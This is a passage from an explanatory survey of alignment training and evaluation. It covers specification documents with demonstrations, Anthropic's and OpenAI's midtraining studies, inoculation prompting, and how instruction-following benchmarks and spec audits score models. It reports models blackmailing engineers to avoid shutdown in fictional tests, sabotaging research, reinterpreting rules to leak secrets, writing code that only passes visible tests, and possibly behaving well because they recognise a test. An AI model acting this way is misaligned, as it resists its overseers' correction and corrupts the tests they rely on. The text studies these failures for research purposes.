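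More demonstrations can make the documents less necessary. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach similar results. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These figures don't count the tokens in the documents. With the most demonstrations, Qwen3 trained only on demonstrations with reasoning did about as well as Qwen3 trained on both. Both were close to zero harmful actions, so harder tests may still reveal a difference. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of the documents might not last through the much longer reasoning training that developers now use.

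### Rules with reasons and rules with more rules

Researchers can use the same method to compare specifications experimentally. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications that share five core rules. The first contains only the rules, the second also explains the values behind each rule, and the third divides each rule into many more specific ones and is as long as the second. The team then trained Qwen models on documents and demonstrations based on each specification, with equal amounts of data.

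Both longer versions led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules, so the result doesn't settle the argument between rules and values. The explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which the model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. For example, a model might read a rule about protecting the company's interests as permission to leak a manager's secrets.

| Specification | Qwen2.5: rule misused | Qwen3: rule misused |
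|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and more specific rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

It makes sense that a stated purpose would help here, because a rule is harder to twist when its purpose is given. The comparison covers only one set of five rules, two related models and one kind of test. Detailed rules could easily work better in a specification for medical advice, where a precise dose may matter more than a general aim.

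### Responses that explain themselves

Anthropic has tested similar ideas on its own models. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

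The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests, kept only responses in which the assistant did nothing wrong, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the resulting transcripts. This reduced the average rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the model's prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant still refused to do wrong, but it now tended to discuss why, for example that altering performance data would falsify a record. Training on these responses reduced harmful actions to about 3%.

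| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice dialogues | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dialogues in the last row worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times their size, even though the assistant in them has no tools and no stake in the outcome, unlike in the tests. The user has the ethical problem, and the assistant only gives advice. In one dialogue, a security engineer at a power company asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to shut off more of the network without human approval.

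Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in a response matter more than the action. They may be right, but their experiments changed several things at once. The extra instructions asked for honesty and deference as well as reflection. For the advice dialogues, Claude also rewrote every response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step the rate of harmful actions was 19%, so dialogues about ethics had very little effect until the responses were good. Good responses contain reasons, but probably also better advice, and no version of the data left out the reasons while keeping the quality of the advice.

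The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the only later training was on general conversations. When the researchers converted the same documents into chat questions and answers, the models learned the content less well. They suggest that models normally learn facts from documents, while a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach the model to make things up. Even after this training, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think.

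### Training close to the test

Training on scenarios that resembled the tests also made the test scores harder to interpret. A developer can get the same lower score by removing the fault that the test was built to detect or by teaching the model to behave well only in that kind of scenario.

Suppose the household-goods company finds that its model misses messages about smoking appliances when the customer doesn't ask for a refund. This failure is a warning that the model may miss other hazards too. If the company now fine-tunes the model on thousands of messages about smoking appliances, the model will pass the test, and the company will no longer have a warning that it may still overlook other hazards, such as the loose cap on the descaler.

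Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to be a real case of this. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weak by itself because the two models differ in other ways. The experiments on Sonnet 4 provide a better one. The copy trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best overall on a broad automated assessment of behaviour, ahead of the copies trained on test-like scenarios.

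Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly against a narrow fault, such as one known trick for getting around a model's safeguards. They object to training on test-like scenarios when the test is meant to measure something broader. They report that, among Anthropic's released models, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on such scenarios.

Anthropic produced all of these results by studying its own models, largely with its own tests. Outside researchers can't repeat the training because Anthropic doesn't release the models' weights. Some of the findings are unflattering to Anthropic, which makes them more credible, but the company chose what to measure and report.

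### OpenAI's contrary result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much weaker effect. The researchers used a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents, such as invented news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, about AIs that choose to behave well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that choose to behave badly, and gave a third no extra documents. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering.

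On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. On most chat tests, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs performed about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. On agentic tests, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

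OpenAI's tentative explanation is that any documents about AI behaviour make the subject more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily in later training. OpenAI also notes that some models may have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

This looks like a contradiction of the other two studies, but the experiments differ in almost every respect.

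| | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the documents | A specification and its reasons | Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that follow it | Fictional AIs that behave well or badly |
| Amount, in tokens | 41 million | up to 350 million | 340 million |
| Later training | Demonstrations that follow the specification | General chat, then in some runs reinforcement learning on harmlessness | Reasoning about mathematics, code and questions, without safety training |
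| Effect of the documents | Large on office tasks | Large on blackmail, and lasted through later training | Small near the documents, mostly absent elsewhere |

OpenAI's documents contained no specification, and its later training contained no demonstrations of the behaviour in the documents. Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor demonstrations alone had nearly as large an effect as the two together, so by their account OpenAI left out half of the method. OpenAI did this deliberately, because safety training might have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

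The comparison with Anthropic is closer because its constitution documents reduced blackmail without any targeted demonstrations. The results partly agree. Blackmail was one of only two chat tests on which OpenAI's two sets of documents had clearly different effects, and the model trained on documents about good AIs did better on it. Anthropic's claim that the effect survives reinforcement learning is narrower than it may seem, because its reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers.

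The findings therefore don't directly contradict each other. None of these studies tested the case that matters most for current models, in which training on documents about a specification comes before a long period of reasoning training aimed at other abilities. OpenAI's result is a reason to doubt that the effect would last in that case.

Google DeepMind's experience falls between the two. It trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desired traits, on demonstrations of those traits, or on both. Demonstrations improved behaviour on all four unfamiliar safety tests, and documents improved it on most of them. Getting any benefit from the documents took many weeks, and early attempts badly damaged the model's other abilities. The first models could list the desired traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

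### When a few demonstrations disagree

Baines and colleagues, who don't work for any of the developers, tested how documents affect what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. They invented a job in which the model assigns crews to trading ships, either by the rules of a fictional charter, which gives priority to crews that have had less work, or by choosing the cheapest crew. In all 8,192 demonstrations, both rules led to the same crew, so what the model learned depended on the documents it had read. When the two rules disagreed, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Real training data also contains mistakes, and these results don't show how well the documents hold up against demonstrations that contradict them.

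The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases that clearly favoured the opposite rule. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

Just 2% of the demonstrations, 164 in all, could cancel the effect of 190 million tokens of documents. The other 98% fit both rules, so they gave no evidence about which one was right, and all 164 that did give evidence supported the opposite rule. A Bayesian predictor might well switch rules too. This is still a practical problem for developers, who won't usually know which few of their demonstrations determine the rule a model learns.

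Asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change either. After it switched to the cheapest crew, it could still describe the charter, and its answers favored following rules over making a profit about as often as before.

The office tasks showed the same weakness to a lesser degree. In Baines and colleagues' own training runs, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 6% of the time after training on documents and clean demonstrations. When 2% of the demonstrations were contrary, the rate was 31%, and when 20% were, it was 67%, the same as with no added training. The documents still helped in the 2% case, where the rate without them was 65%. Qwen3 was less sensitive to contrary demonstrations.

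Two further experiments tested how much stating a principle helps in cases the demonstrations don't cover. The charter has seven clauses that can decide a case, and in one experiment the demonstrations covered only five. Models learned those five equally well with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the documents described these two clauses without worked cases, so part of it had come from the examples in the documents rather than the description.

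The other experiment replaced the ambiguous demonstrations with reinforcement learning on the same cases. For a model that didn't reason before answering, the documents raised charter-following by only 8 points, compared with 34 after training on demonstrations. A version that did reason sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew. This supports the suspicion that later reinforcement learning can weaken a principle's effect on a model's behaviour while leaving the model's knowledge of it intact. However, the experiment used a single artificial task, and Baines and colleagues accept that developers may have better training methods than the public ones the study used.

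### Inoculation prompting

Even a single sentence of written text can also change what a model learns from demonstrations. In *inoculation prompting*, a developer starts with demonstrations that show a wanted behaviour and an unwanted one together. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, trains the model on the result, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The model then shows much less of the unwanted behaviour than if it had been trained without the instruction. Two groups came up with the idea separately and published it in October 2025 under the same main title.

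Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The resulting model used both Spanish and capitals, even on unrelated questions. They also trained on the same answers with an instruction added to the prompts. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with ordinary letters.

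The training loss probably explains this result. The loss is large when the model gives the demonstrated response a low probability. If the prompt doesn't mention Spanish, a Spanish answer is improbable, so training changes the model's weights to make Spanish more likely in general. If the prompt asks for Spanish, a Spanish answer is already probable, so the model has little to learn about answering in Spanish. The capitals are still improbable, so the model learns to use them.

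In support of this, Tan and colleagues found that instructions describing the unwanted behaviour worked, while similar ones that left it out did not. In another test, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked nearly as well as asking for Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching test with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals.

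The same mechanism may work in reverse. Kutasov and colleagues mention that training reduced harmful actions more when they placed an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses. Good behaviour is less expected after such an instruction, so the model has more to learn from it.

The method also has more serious uses than the Spanish example. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general, for example by expressing hostility to people. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this side effect by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. The models still wrote insecure code, presumably because the instruction described general malice but didn't mention code.

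In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on programs that cheat by producing only the answer that a visible test expects. Adding an instruction to the training prompts to write code that passes only that test led to more correct programs and less cheating after training. With two of the four instructions they tried, a small Qwen model solved more problems than it had before training, even though every program in its training data was a cheat. One of the best additions to the prompts was an in-context example of a cheating program.

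Another of their experiments resembles the company's mix-up between hazards and refunds. In a set of restaurant reviews, every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low one. A model trained on these learned to rely on whether a review mentioned ambiance. When the training prompts stated that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings, the model relied on this much less and became more accurate on reviews with the opposite pattern. Similarly, a company whose old hazard reports nearly all came with refund requests might add "messages that ask for a refund are usually escalated" to its training prompts, then leave that sentence out when it uses the model. Nobody has tested this on such data, and the company would first have to notice the pattern.

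The main limit of the method is that a developer can only ask for a fault it already knows about. Small changes of wording also matter. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at stopping a model from agreeing with users' mistakes. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. Across four settings, the correlation between that strength and the later benefit ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. This rule doesn't help when the model won't follow the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to bring out harmful behaviour often failed to do so, perhaps because the models refused.

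Certain prompts may also still bring out the unwanted behaviour after training, as Tan and colleagues found. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to. Both groups tested the method only with training on demonstrations, so their results do not show how well it works with reinforcement learning.

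## What zero-shot, few-shot and instruction-following tests measure

Most claims about how well a model follows instructions or learns from examples rest on test scores. A model can lose points for several unrelated reasons, and the score alone doesn't show which applied.

### What goes into a score

To get a point on a typical test question, a model has to work out what the question asks for, get the answer right, and write it in a form that the scoring program recognises. Roughly:

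score = p(right task) × p(right answer | right task) × p(recognised format | right answer)

The formula leaves out lucky guesses, which matter on multiple-choice tests.

Suppose the household-goods company compares two models on 100 customer messages, with an instruction and no examples. The first model judges 95 messages correctly but gives the exact label only 60% of the time. Otherwise it writes something like "Staff should look at this one", which the company's software rejects. The second model judges 80 correctly and always gives the exact label. If the first model's format errors are spread evenly across its correct and incorrect judgements, it scores 57 and the second scores 80. A few examples that show the labels might fix the first model's format and raise its score to 95, although it would be no better at recognising a hazard.

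A zero-shot score depends heavily on how completely the instruction specifies the task and the format. A few-shot score depends less on the instruction, but it also depends on how the model responds to the particular examples in the prompt. Since even randomly labelled examples can raise a score, a gain from examples doesn't show that the model learned the task from them.

### One maths test, three rankings

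Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* how much these details can matter. They tested three open models from 2024 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Mathstral 7B is tuned for mathematical reasoning, while Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are general-purpose models. The examples were randomly chosen problems from the dataset with their written solutions.

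The researchers extracted the final answer from each response in two ways. One was a fixed rule that looked for the dataset's own format, four hash signs followed by a number. The other was a follow-up prompt asking the model to state only its final answer.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | Qwen 88.6% | Mathstral 83.8% | Llama 67.3% |
| Eight examples, model asked for its final answer | Qwen 86.4% | Llama 79.8% | Mathstral 73.0% |
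| One example, fixed rule | Mathstral 60.8% | Llama 10.6% | Qwen 3.0% |

Qwen scores highest of the three models in the first two rows and very low in the last. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the low score, because both ways of reading the answer used the same written solutions, and Qwen scored 86.9% when the researchers asked it for its final answer after one example.

More examples made Qwen use the expected format more often. The fourth column below shows the score divided by the share of responses in which the rule found an answer.

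| Examples | Score with fixed rule | No valid answer found | Correct when an answer was found | Score when asked for final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 82.4% | 84% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 88% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 87% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 85% | 84.5% |

The last two columns show that Qwen's mathematics hardly changed, although the second column alone would suggest that it learns mathematics very quickly from examples.

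With a written format instruction and one example, only 0.7% of Qwen's responses had no valid answer, a lower rate than with 16 examples and no instruction. But Qwen's score when asked for its final answer fell from 86.9% to 83.4%, possibly because of the instruction.

### Worked solutions for models that already reason

Examples used to do more than show a format, and even the instruction-tuned FLAN did better with them. For mathematics, the standard method from 2022 onwards was *chain-of-thought* prompting, where each example includes a step-by-step solution. Models of that time tended to answer straight away, and the worked solutions got them to reason first. Other researchers soon found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could have a similar effect without any examples.

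Newer models usually write out their steps anyway. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether worked solutions still help these models. It used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, along with Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and 5,000 harder problems from school competitions. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, so the tests compared that instruction alone with the same instruction plus examples.

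The examples seemed to help at first because they ended in a form that the scoring program could read, which made scoring errors less likely. Common scoring programs took the last number in the response as the answer, even if the model had put its answer in a box and then mentioned another number. When the researchers changed the program to read the number in the box, the zero-shot scores rose above the few-shot ones.

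They then tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, including random selection, similar problems and problems with long solutions. For the stronger models, most scores were no better than the zero-shot score. Where examples raised the GSM8K score, the gain was around 0.2 points. Examples with solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, worked better than the usual ones. They scored higher than zero-shot in a few settings, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems with six examples.

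Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. Their best evidence is that replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, and the largest Qwen model sometimes did slightly better with the damaged examples. They also plotted Qwen2.5 7B's attention while it wrote an answer, and found that it attended much more to the instruction and the question than to the examples.

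"Ignore" is probably too strong, because the attention plots cover a few cases and one model, and examples can affect an answer indirectly, through the model's processing of the question. When Cheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, adding eight examples evidently changed many of the model's solutions, though it fixed about as many as it spoiled. The model made 183 errors without examples and 182 with them, but it got only 91 problems wrong both times.

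In experiments by Pushkin and colleagues, examples clearly hurt one model, Mathstral. It scored at most 74.2% when the examples were solutions from the dataset, about ten points below its zero-shot score. Format can't explain the drop, because fewer than 1% of its responses lacked a valid answer when the researchers asked for one. The researchers couldn't reproduce Mistral's published score of 77.1% with examples, but easily exceeded it without them.

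The most likely cause is the style of the solutions. When the examples were Mathstral's own correct solutions, it scored 81.6 to 83.6%, almost the same as with no examples. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating an unfamiliar style interferes with solving the problem. For a model that wouldn't otherwise write out its steps, the examples help more than the unfamiliar style hurts. Llama gained 12 or 13 points from dataset examples, though "Let's think step by step" raised its score slightly more, to 81.4%.

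The evidence that examples lower scores is weaker for Qwen. The study's text gives Qwen's best score with dataset examples as 83.4%, but the results table includes 87.6%, only one point below the zero-shot score. Pushkin and colleagues call Mathstral and Qwen "reasoning-specialized", but neither is one of the newer models that reason at length before answering. Both studies tested only older kinds of model, and only on mathematics. Newer reasoning models seem likely to gain even less from worked solutions to school maths problems, but these results don't establish this.

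### Where examples still help

Cheng and colleagues found that weaker or older models, including Llama 2 7B and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, still solved significantly more problems when the prompt included worked solutions. Examples also still help with format when the instruction doesn't fully specify it, as with Qwen and the four hash signs.

Models are trained extensively on school mathematics, but some tasks have rules that a model can't have learned in training. Examples still make a large difference on those tasks because they contain information that is missing from the rest of the prompt. Jiao and colleagues found such a difference with invented words, and Mishra and colleagues found one with reports of political violence.

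When comparing models, it makes sense to report zero-shot and few-shot scores separately, along with the exact prompt and how the answers were read. Pushkin and colleagues recommend free-form zero-shot tests for models that reason well. That is reasonable for measuring mathematical ability, but a test without examples can't measure how well a model learns an unfamiliar rule from examples.

### Requirements that a program can check

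Instruction-following tests mainly measure whether a model follows format requirements, which are only a nuisance in a maths test. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these tests, IFEval. Each of its 541 prompts combines a task with one or more requirements that a short program can check. There are 25 types of requirement, such as using at least a certain number of words, avoiding commas, mentioning a keyword three times or replying entirely in capital letters.

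This avoids arguments about whether a response is "funny" or "detailed" enough, but a program can reject a response that follows the instruction. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a simple text match fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type. IFEval has a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also tries removing the asterisks, the first line or the last line of the response, in every combination, and accepts the response if any version passes. This allows for an added opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass a response that is one line too long.

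IFEval checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, not whether the model did the task well. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words, so a short answer with the wrong name passes.

Researchers can report the share of requirements that a model met or the share of prompts in which it met all of them. In November 2023, under strict scoring, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the requirements and met all of them in 76.9% of the prompts. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 55.8% and 43.1%.

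The gap between how often a model meets each requirement and how often it meets all of them grows with the number of requirements per prompt. If a model meets each of five requirements 95% of the time and the failures are independent, it meets all five 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If the failures always occur together, the figure is 95%. If no two failures occur in the same response, it is 75%, because the five 5% failure rates add up to 25%.

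Which score matters depends on the use. A product description with the right tone and length may still be useful if it lacks one of its five keywords. But when the company's model has to give the right label in the right format, an output that meets only one of those requirements is useless to the software.

### Tests that succeeded IFEval

By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, which tests 25 types of requirement. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had become good at those 25 types rather than at following precise instructions in general. Some developers had openly generated training data from IFEval's own categories. The paper's test, IFBench, has 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. When it was released in July 2025, leading models including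 GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

Some of that difference may be because the new requirements are harder. Better evidence of overfitting comes from an experiment that trained models on the same requirements as the test but with different numbers. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences would be tested on limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models whose training covered the tested range.

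Training against checkable requirements can also make a model neglect the task. Pyatkin and colleagues gave Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, further reinforcement learning that rewarded responses for meeting such requirements.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat responses | 33.5 | 21.3 |

When asked to write a tiramisu recipe without repeating a word, most models write a decent recipe but break the rule. Models trained to follow the rule tend to write worse recipes in order to keep it. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a second reward for overall quality.

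*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) scores the content of a response as well as its format. A model writes a document on a given topic, and its score is the weighted share of requirements the document meets, including requirements about what the text must discuss. Short programs check some requirements and a judge model checks the rest. A document with the right format but no useful content scores close to zero.

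Most of the 784 tasks have an outline, and each requirement applies to one section of it. For instance, one section of an article about ice hockey must be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. In the remaining tasks, every requirement applies to the whole response, as in IFEval. These tasks were harder for almost every model, although they had far fewer requirements.

| Model | Requirements for one section | Requirements for the whole response |
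|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Of the nine models in the main comparison, GPT-5.5 came first on requirements for one section and fifth on requirements for the whole response. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, was far behind GPT-5.5 on single-section requirements but level with it on whole-response requirements. Goldstein and colleagues found that the number of requirements doesn't explain why the commercial models' scores dropped so much, and it isn't clear what does. The judge model may account for some of the drop, since its agreement with human annotators was only moderate (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

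Even a score of 0.96 may mean that most documents miss at least one requirement. If a model meets each of 20 unrelated requirements 96% of the time, only about 44% of its documents meet all of them.

### Ten versions of the same prompt

All these scores come from fixed sets of prompts. A model that passes one prompt might fail another that asks for nearly the same thing. In a small trial with Qwen3 8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" turned many passes into failures.

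In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote nine variants of every IFEval prompt. Three reword the prompt. Three add a requirement that doesn't conflict with the original ones and isn't scored. The other three change either a detail of the original requirement (such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400") or the task it belongs to. Their measure, *reliable@10*, is the share of prompts for which a model passes the original and all nine variants.

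The study covered 46 models. The table shows the most reliable model and the one with the largest relative drop. The last row is calculated from the first.

| Prompts that the model has to pass | GPT-5 | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9% | 58.0% |
| Original and three rewordings | 90.4% | 41.4% |
| Original and three with an added requirement | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Original and three with a changed requirement or task | 88.7% | 34.2% |
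| All ten | 78.4% | 22.2% |
| All ten, if every prompt passed independently at the original rate | 66% | 0.4% |

Part of such a drop comes from the measure itself, because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If a model passes each of ten variants of a prompt 90% of the time and the results are independent, it passes all ten only 35% of the time. Real results aren't independent, because variants of the same prompt are similar and a model tends to pass or fail them together. Suppose a model passes every variant of half the prompts, and passes each variant of the other half 80% of the time. Its average is still 90%, but it passes all ten variants for 55% of the prompts. If it passes every variant of 90% of the prompts and none of the others, it passes all ten variants for 90% of the prompts, the same as its average.

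The last two rows of the table suggest a strong correlation, especially for the small model. Qwen3-0.6B seems to pass some prompts in almost any version and many others only sometimes. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the variants are no harder than the originals.

Two models with similar scores on the original prompts can therefore differ in reliability. Among the 26 open models, Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on the original prompts but 7th when models had to pass all ten versions.

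GPT-5 lost 5.5 points when it had to pass three rewordings as well as the original, and 17.5 points when it had to pass all nine variants. Six of the nine ask for something slightly different, so the larger drop doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone. It is still a practical weakness, because users vary their requests in all these ways. The test covers only IFEval's kinds of requirement and doesn't assess the content of the responses.

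Dong and colleagues found that a model becomes more reliable when it writes several responses and a program picks one that passes its check. With three tries per prompt, Qwen3 4B became more reliable than Llama 3.3 70B, which had been the most reliable open model with one try. The household-goods company could use this method to make sure every reply is one of its two labels, although the program couldn't check whether the label was right.

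### When ignoring the instruction looks like success

A model can score well on a task without following the instruction, as Webson and Pavlick's results with T0++ showed. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, address this by giving a model the same question twice, with a different instruction each time. The first instruction is the usual one. The second asks for a wrong option on a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to a maths problem.

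They score both responses against the original correct answer, so a high score under the second instruction is bad. They then look only at questions that the model got right the first time:

failure rate = p(original answer under the unusual instruction | correct answer under the usual one)

Including questions that the model couldn't answer can make it look better at following unusual instructions than it is. On one set of maths problems, the smallest model solved only 27% under the usual instruction. When asked to double the answer, it gave the original answer only 27% of the time, but on the problems it could solve, it failed to follow the instruction 61% of the time.

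The models were five sizes of Qwen3.5, with step-by-step thinking switched off. The table shows their results on a reading test for schoolchildren with four options per question, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Model size | Correct when asked for the correct option | Correct when asked for a wrong option | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 69.0% | 95.7% |
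| 2 billion | 81.1% | 80.6% | 98.0% |
| 4 billion | 90.6% | 74.9% | 80.7% |
| 9 billion | 92.8% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.3% | 4.2% |

The 2-billion-parameter model's score hardly changed when the prompt asked for the reverse. An ordinary test wouldn't include the reversed prompt, so it would show the model as a fairly good reader that does what the prompt asks. Ability rose steadily with size, while compliance with the prompt rose mostly between 4 and 27 billion parameters.

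The improvement with size wasn't consistent across tasks. On one set of maths problems, the failure rate rose from 5% for the 9-billion-parameter model to 18% for the largest. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's average failure rate of 57% hid large differences between the three wordings of the instruction. The spread was so large that the model must have followed one wording almost always and failed to follow another most of the time.

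The failure rate also depends on things other than compliance. A model that picked options at random after the unusual instruction would fail 25% of the time on the reading test and 50% of the time on the sentiment test, so some of the middling figures are hard to interpret. In the maths test, any number other than the original answer counts as a success, even if it isn't the requested double. Some failures may also reflect a lack of ability. With thinking switched off and an instruction to give only the final answer, a model has to solve the problem and double the result without writing out any steps, which is harder than just solving it. Farajidizaji and Raina tested only one family of models, and larger models in other families also have trouble with counterintuitive instructions.

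The company could easily adapt this method by running the same messages through its model with two instructions, one to escalate all hazards and one to escalate only hazards that involve kettles. A model that follows the instructions should stop escalating the smoking heater under the second instruction. If it escalates the heater both times, its good score on the first run came from what it already treats as urgent.

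## Checking a deployed model against what was intended

The household-goods company can check its model by comparing the labels with the ones it wanted. A general assistant is harder to check because its behaviour specification covers everything from honesty to tone, and it takes part in millions of conversations that nobody at the developer reads. An audit tests a sample of the assistant's behaviour against the specification and uses the result to estimate how well the rest follows it.

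### From a document to a score

Most audits of this kind have the same steps.

1. Divide the specification into statements that a response can meet or break.
2. Write several prompts for each statement, in situations where a model might plausibly break it.
3. Collect the model's responses.
4. Have a judge model decide whether each response meets the statement.
5. Have people check some of the prompts and verdicts.

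*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six developers in roughly this way. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec asks the assistant to be "rationally optimistic". To test this, GPT-4.1 proposed situations, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and turned each one into messages from a user. When GPT-4.1 itself replied to the student, it made unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more balanced encouragement.

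Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published documents that Ahmed and colleagues counted as behaviour specifications. For these three, the main measure was *three-way consistency*, in which a developer's model responds to prompts about the developer's own document and then judges its own responses. The researchers consider this a minimum standard because, although outsiders may dispute what a statement means, a model's responses should at least satisfy its developer's document when the same model judges them.

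| Developer | Document | Statements | Prompts | Responses that met the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution, 2023 version | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | Model Spec | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | Rules for Sparrow, a chatbot from 2022 | 23 | 460 | 64% |

The scores differ by almost 18 points, but they can't be used to rank the developers, because each developer's models were judged against a different document by a different judge. Google's score is especially hard to interpret, since the audit applied Sparrow's rules to much later Gemini models. Lenient self-judging probably doesn't explain much, because scores averaged over judges from all three developers were similar.

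The scores also don't estimate how often users see a violation, because the researchers chose prompts to get both good and bad responses. For each statement, they picked 20 prompts spread evenly over GPT-4.1's ratings from 1 to 5. Twenty prompts are too few to measure precisely how often a model meets a single statement. If it does so in 16 of 20 cases, its true rate on such prompts could easily be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

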